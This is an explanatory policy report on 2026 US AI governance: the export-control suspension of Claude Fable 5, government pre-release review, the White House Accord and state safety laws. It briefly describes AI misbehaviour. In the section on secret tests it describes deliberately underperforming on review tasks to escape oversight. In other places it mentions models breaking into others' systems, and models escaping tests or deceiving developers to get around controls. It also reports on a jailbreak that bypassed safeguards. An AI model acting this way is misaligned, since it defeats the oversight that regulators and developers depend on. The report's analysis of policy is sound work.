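The directive's part about people inside the country builds on an old idea in export law called a deemed export. If an American laboratory shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in Texas, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. The ordinary rule exempts permanent residents and covers technology and source code. Claude's users receive answers, not the weights or code, so the directive went well beyond the ordinary rule. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

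The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic and the government disagree about what led to the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the jailbreak the company had seen was narrow. According to the statement, the jailbreak essentially asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if this was enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one. A person familiar with the company told Fortune that officials gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

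David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly issued the order. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to cooperate. Sacks denied any connection to the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

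The government restored access in stages, first letting a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

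Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic had tested other models on the one exploit in Amazon's report, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

Anthropic has the better case on how serious the jailbreak was. It ran the tests itself, but it named the models and many of them were on public sale, so Amazon or the government could easily have contradicted it. The government also accepted a narrow fix, which would be strange if it thought the safeguards had failed in general. Sacks has a point about cooperation, though. Anthropic built a better filter in under three weeks, so there was something to fix, and officials who hear about a jailbreak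 on a Thursday can't be certain by Friday that it is harmless. But they could have ordered Anthropic to restrict the model's security work while they checked.

### Sorting users by passport

Nationality was a poor way to decide who could use Fable 5. The jailbreak worked just as well for Americans, and a ban on foreigners would not have affected the two men who asked chatbots about explosives before the Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings, since both were American. The ban affected foreign engineers who worked on Claude, and would presumably also have stopped most staff at Britain's AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, from testing them again.

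Checking every user's nationality would also be difficult because many people use Claude through other companies' products. An American business that builds Claude into its help desk would have to check its own foreign employees and contractors, and possibly its customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for every internal tool or automated agent that might send work to the suspended models. Even with these checks, a determined spy could borrow an American's account, and foreigners with honest uses, such as a Canadian nurse, would lose access.

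The government's partial reopening on 26 June was more sensible because it approved particular organisations. A hospital or software company has an address, a reputation and a security team that the developer can call. Approving organisations individually is slower than open sale and favours big organisations over small ones, but the decision to grant access then has some connection to whether the user is dangerous.

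The directive also did political damage. British hospitals had been using Fable 5, according to the MP Al Carns. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that those who control another country's infrastructure can shut it off. Foreign governments had worried about this for years, and the directive gave them an example. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. A company has a reason to report fewer weaknesses if reporting one can get its product banned the same day.

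### Chinese models in American companies

Businesses that want models nobody can switch off can already get them, usually from Chinese developers. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into American companies' use of these models.

Open-weight models are widely used. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic it handled, measured in tokens (the chunks of text that models process), went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers probably care about price more than most, so this isn't the share for the whole economy. But the data also leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

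Airbnb is one of those companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that its customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Cursor, a popular programming tool, has its own coding model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The companies say they choose models for performance, speed, cost and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when companies buy access from the developer.

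The chairs compare this to Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American phone networks before Congress paid billions of dollars to remove it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system would take six months, though it could replace most of its Chinese models faster. Replacing a model is inconvenient, but much easier than removing equipment from thousands of phone towers.

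The chairs raise two security concerns. The first is that customers' data could be sent to China. Airbnb greatly reduces this risk by running its Chinese models on servers in the United States. The second is that the models may behave badly in ways ordinary tests miss. Uren finds this part of their report "a bit handwavy", since it could be true of any AI system. At least one company, DoorDash, treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

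The stronger worry is that attackers will use models anyone can download. Z.ai is on a US trade blacklist that restricts what Americans may sell to it, but its models are still open to everyone. The chairs cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back five months earlier. Someone could remove the open model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In September and October 2026 an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

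Banning Chinese models from American offices wouldn't prevent an attack like that. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to require companies to list the models inside their products. These measures might reduce dependence on China, but they wouldn't restrict criminals' access to the models. The chairs also want a national effort to build American open models, which would give companies an alternative but also give attackers another good model if its developers were careless.

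### China's draft export controls

China may restrict exports of its AI technology. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence. The list isn't final, but exporters of these technologies already have to register in advance, which no earlier revision required.

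The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China's planned export limits would cover the core technology of models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters (mostly weights) or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance. "Important data" means information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, states that the export bans would cover models trained on especially sensitive national data and AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

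The stated reasons of China's commerce ministry include keeping AI under human control and stopping non-state groups from using it to attack infrastructure. American officials give similar reasons for their own controls. China may also want a bargaining tool, since it has used the same list to control rare-earth processing, for which other countries depend on it.

China and the United States have taken nearly opposite approaches to restricting foreign access. Under the Chinese draft, putting a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, but AsiaOne reported that letting foreigners use the model through a website or app does not. America's June directive stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights never left Anthropic's control. China's approach is easier to enforce because a company knows much more reliably where it has sent a model's weights than who is using the model.

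The draft exempts open-source technology and research that are already public. No licence could recall Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 now anyway.

Future open releases are less certain. The draft promises simplified procedures for them, including automatic licences, so it doesn't end China's policy of giving models away. But Beijing could stop issuing those licences. The House chairs cite reports that it has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, and the terms of use for some new Chinese models already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Cursor can keep the version of Kimi it has but can't count on getting the next one. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the company is looking into phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

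## How secrecy and government review shape release decisions

Export controls apply once a developer has decided to offer a model. Until recently, developers alone decided when to release a model and who would get it first. In 2026 the US government began to take part in these decisions, mostly out of public view.

### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk. Instead, OpenAI published a version about a twelfth of the size, then a larger one in May, another in August and the full model in November. This became the standard example of staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and looks for harm between them.

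OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in steps produced some evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the version half its size scored 6.72, so the last step added little credibility. OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI was no longer the only one deciding whether to release the full model, because two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy in August. Training it took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

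Some researchers called OpenAI's caution a publicity stunt. Anthropic faced similar complaints in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

Mythos Preview could find flaws that had survived for decades and write exploits for them overnight. Anthropic reported that one flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company worried most about the model's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack. In the Linux kernel, for example, it linked several flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

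Outsiders confirmed much of this. Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours, it completed 22 steps on average. The institute noted that its test network had no defenders, so the result didn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

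Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in writing exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of free use at the time, so people were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners.

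So the warning about exploits was well founded, whatever it did for Anthropic's publicity.

Anthropic first gave access to about 50 organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, and added roughly 150 more on 2 June. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members came from more than 15 countries, and many supplied power, water or healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

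The first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then. But Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need tools this good eventually, so the programme had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

### Waiting while a rival catches up

A developer with a dangerous model can delay it, give it to selected users, release it with extra safeguards or release it to everyone with few restrictions. Delay is the safest option if nobody else has a similar model, but it leaves defenders without the model. Restricted access helps some defenders, and the developer has to choose which. Safeguards let far more people use the model, but they block some honest work and someone may get past them.

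Developers can combine these options, as Anthropic did. It planned to try its new safeguards on a weaker model first, where a failure would do less harm. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 worldwide, and Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards within two days. The jailbreak seems to have been narrow, but a week is a short time to go from having no adequate safeguards to relying on them.

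Whether a developer should limit a new model to chosen users depends heavily on what rivals are about to do. Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the chosen users fix 20 a week. If attackers get nothing similar for 26 weeks, defenders will have fixed 520 flaws by then. If a rival releases an equally good model after eight weeks, attackers can start looking for the 840 that remain. From then on, restricting the first model does little except keep it from defenders its developer didn't choose.

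The developer doesn't know when a rival will release, so it has to multiply the benefit of each extra week by the chance that no rival has released yet. If that benefit is 20 fixed flaws, the week is worth 18 on average when the chance is 90%, but only two when it is 10%. The sales lost by waiting are the same in both cases.

A company can therefore release a model sooner because it expects a rival to release one. If OpenAI expects Anthropic to release a model next month, OpenAI has less reason to hold back its own. Once OpenAI releases its model, Anthropic has less reason to wait. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. That was a good reason to help defenders quickly, but a weaker reason to keep Mythos Preview restricted for years.

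If the US government asked every developer to delay release, it could keep two American companies from rushing to beat each other, but it would have no such influence over a Chinese company.

### The June 2026 executive order

The US government started with informal agreements. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in early May to let federal testers examine new models before release.

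Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that in late May the White House abruptly postponed President Trump's signing of an AI executive order after it had already invited AI executives. Trump said he didn't want to slow innovation, but he signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model. The final order allows up to 30, which a law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026) describes as a compromise between officials worried about security and others who opposed regulation.

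The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a voluntary process:

1. A developer asks the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
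3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners" to use the model early.
4. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, so the public might wait much longer. News reports usually describe the 30 days, incorrectly, as the period before public release.

The order doesn't specify how to choose those partners, but it directs CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. A programme built around large technology companies is most likely to leave out these defenders.

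Giving the decision to the NSA makes sense because few other agencies know as much about hacking. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own use for a powerful new model. The process lets it learn what the model can do, and perhaps start using it, weeks before most defenders. The order requires the government to protect developers' secrets and limit its own use of the models, but leaves the details to the agencies.

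Trump's order also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for new models. Lawyers writing for Mondaq predicted that companies might still feel obliged to take part, because refusing could attract scrutiny from national security officials. They were at least partly right. Ten days after the order, the government used export law to force Fable 5 off the market, which showed every developer what officials could do without a licensing system.

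### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Stan describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer".

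On 26 June OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would go only to customers the administration had approved. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that there were about 20 of these customers and that OpenAI named none of them. OpenAI thought the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and didn't cross the company's danger threshold. It accepted the limits as a temporary step but said this kind of government process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

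Officials approved these 20 customers before they had finished designing the new process. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained of "No law. No process. No oversight." That was a little unfair, since the order had called for a process and the agencies still had over a month to design one. But other companies that wanted to become customers had no published rules to meet and nobody obvious to appeal to.

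### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration finished the framework by the beginning of August but didn't publish it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even say whether one had happened. But Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

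A Semafor column argued that people were reading too much into the secrecy. According to the column, private companies know far more about AI safety than the government does, and nobody can yet certify a general-purpose model as safe. On this view, the review mainly gives the government advance notice of new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

If that is a fair description of the review, the public shouldn't treat a reviewed model as one the government has judged safe. The easiest way to prevent that mistake would be to publish what the review covers.

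The same column cites a Politico report that the review would cover only the best products from American developers and exempt cheaper AI software. This would probably leave out most open-weight models, since many of the best are cheap and come from Chinese developers. The US government can hardly expect those developers to submit their models voluntarily, and a small American company might struggle to afford a month's delay. But testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterward.

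### Britain's testers lose access

AISI had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release but was not given access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched for approved partners on 1 September. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model at the time.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, since "they're American companies". Neither company confirmed the request to ITPro.

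AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and on 1 December it published results showing how GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra performed in attacks on its hardest test network. As Politico described it, the request was also about who tested first, and AISI could still test the models later. But warnings are most useful before a release, because British hospitals can't prepare for a new kind of attack if their government's experts first see the model on release day.

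Americans also lose access to test results. AISI publishes many of its results, including the reasons to doubt them, while the American review is confidential. An American power company can read AISI's findings when AISI tests a model first, but if only the NSA tests it, the company depends on someone in government to pass on a warning.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, and then bring in an independent auditor. A board committee should receive the reports and make sure managers fix any problems.

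This is useful because the first layer covers models in training as well as those on sale. It also includes a request that companies stop their models from breaking into other people's systems, as several models had done that year.

The accord's weakness is that if an auditor reported something alarming to the board, no one would be required to tell the government or the public. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that the accord doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, and has no penalties. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described the accord as "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than companies grading only their own.

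Trump called the accord that top tech firms signed to police their own AI development "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he suggested about ten people would watch over it. He announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later, but El Cronista found nothing that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the accord's steps into law.

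### When secrecy helps

One good reason to keep the tests secret is that people can cheat on a test they have seen. Companies usually cheat to raise their scores, but a developer that wants to avoid government review would want a lower one. Suppose a model is subject to review if it completes at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and a new model completes 55. A developer who knew the tasks could train the model to fail six of them, and it would escape review while remaining almost as dangerous. A foreign intelligence agency could also study the tasks to learn which attacks American officials fear most.

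This is a reason to hide the tasks, but a much weaker reason to hide everything else. Students know the syllabus and the pass mark before an exam and learn their results afterwards, but they don't see the questions in advance. The government could likewise publish the types of ability it measures, the rules for choosing early users and the number of models it has reviewed. The case for hiding the exact threshold is stronger, since a developer might stop just short of it, but officials could describe it in general terms.

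There is also good reason to keep a flaw secret until people can fix it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and, by the model's estimate, found 6,202 serious flaws. Publishing that list immediately would have given attackers thousands of targets.

Anthropic partly addressed the problem of trust by publishing a hash, a short code computed from a document, for many unfixed flaws. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but changing even one letter of the document produces a different hash. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the company didn't invent the discovery afterwards. This makes exaggeration riskier, although outsiders still can't tell how serious a flaw is while it remains secret.

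### The cryptography findings

Fixing a browser flaw may take only one patch from one company, but a flaw in the mathematics behind an encryption method is much harder to fix, because everyone who uses that method has to replace it.

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement on OpenAI's website that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses that affect some of the encryption now protecting the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

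Anthropic doesn't always keep such findings secret. In July it published weaknesses that Mythos Preview had found in two encryption methods, as CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* describes. One was a candidate for a future standard and the other a simplified version of a common method. Few people, if any, relied on either to protect real data, so publishing helped researchers and put almost nobody at risk. The December findings, by contrast, concern encryption in everyday use.

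The government had issued its own warnings three days earlier. The NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and urged national security agencies to upgrade. But a joint statement by the NSA and two other US offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the two warnings were "answering different questions" (ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*). Most encrypted data is safe today, but spies are already copying encrypted files in the hope of reading them later. A file that must stay secret until 2040 could therefore be at risk even if its owner upgrades next year.

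Secrecy seems right here, at least for now, because publishing the methods would help attackers immediately, while defenders would need years to respond. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery "valid". A spokeswoman for the prime minister said the centre agreed with the Americans that there was no immediate and widespread threat. An ally can therefore check a secret finding without its publication, which makes it harder to justify denying Britain's AI testers access to new models.

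But this secrecy makes it harder for other organizations to decide how quickly to upgrade. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule. Britain is keeping its target dates of 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for everyone else. A bank that doesn't know which algorithms are weak, or how weak, can't easily tell whether to follow the companies' timetable or Britain's. Its best clue is probably that the companies know the details and are hurrying.

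Partial secrecy also leads people to guess. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare, said that AI companies had briefed him and that he couldn't give details. Asked what was affected, he said to assume "anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography", according to Gongora, in *Digital security*. Those two methods protect a large share of internet traffic. Bloomingbit then relayed a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA used in online finance. It also reported a sharp fall in the price of Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves. Axios, as quoted in ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, said the difficulty is to warn the public without causing panic or helping people who want to misuse AI.

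The secret also won't last forever. The companies acknowledge in their statement that labs outside the United States are doing this research too. Two American labs found weaknesses independently within months, so a third developer could plausibly do the same and might not tell anyone. The companies give no date for publishing the methods. Their statement would be easier to trust if they promised to publish once the most important systems had moved to safer encryption.

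### When secrecy protects officials

The secrecy around the government's review is harder to defend, because outsiders can't tell whether the NSA's classified benchmark measures anything useful. By contrast, when Anthropic and AISI published their results for Mythos Preview, Epoch AI compared them with about 15 other sets of tests and concluded that the model was better at some things than others. If the NSA's benchmark is badly designed, the people best able to spot the mistake would never see it, and a dangerous model could pass unnoticed or a harmless one could be delayed by a month.

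Officials could also use secret rules to help friends and punish critics. Suppose two companies submit equally capable models, and the government lets one choose 200 early customers and the other 20. The second company could use published criteria to show that officials had treated it unfairly. If the criteria are secret, officials can always say that the classified results were different, and the company may not know how many customers its rival got.

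There is no public evidence that anyone has abused the review in this way. In June the government restricted both Anthropic, which was suing it, and OpenAI, which had just signed a deal with the Pentagon. But Anthropic had already lost business after refusing the Pentagon's terms, so companies have good reason to fear offending officials. A company that needs the government's permission to launch may also hesitate to criticise it.

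### What state laws require

State laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and describe any part outside evaluators played in it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

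New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Unlike the White House Accord, it will make audits a legal duty.

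California lets developers leave out details that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets, but they must explain in general terms what they removed and why. This is a sensible compromise that the federal government could adopt in its framework. State reports aren't a substitute for a good test, because a developer can honestly publish a weak safety plan. Developers also usually publish the report on a model when they release it, which is too late for anyone else to prepare.

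The largest gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. California requires large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks and to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. But the state keeps those summaries confidential, and a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it releases the model. A company could use a powerful model for months to write code or design its successor without telling the public that the model exists.

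Incident-reporting rules only partly fill this gap. California requires developers to report a loss of control that kills or injures someone, but its definitions may not cover a model that escapes from a test and hurts nobody. They can cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in some circumstances. The public might therefore learn of a breach like the one at Hugging Face only if the developer or the victim discloses it.

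The federal review leaves out most of this too, because it takes place in the 30 days before a planned release. A developer can ask the government to assess a model still in development but is not required to. OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses in encryption with models they had not released, and chose to tell the government. A company could probably keep such a discovery secret legally.
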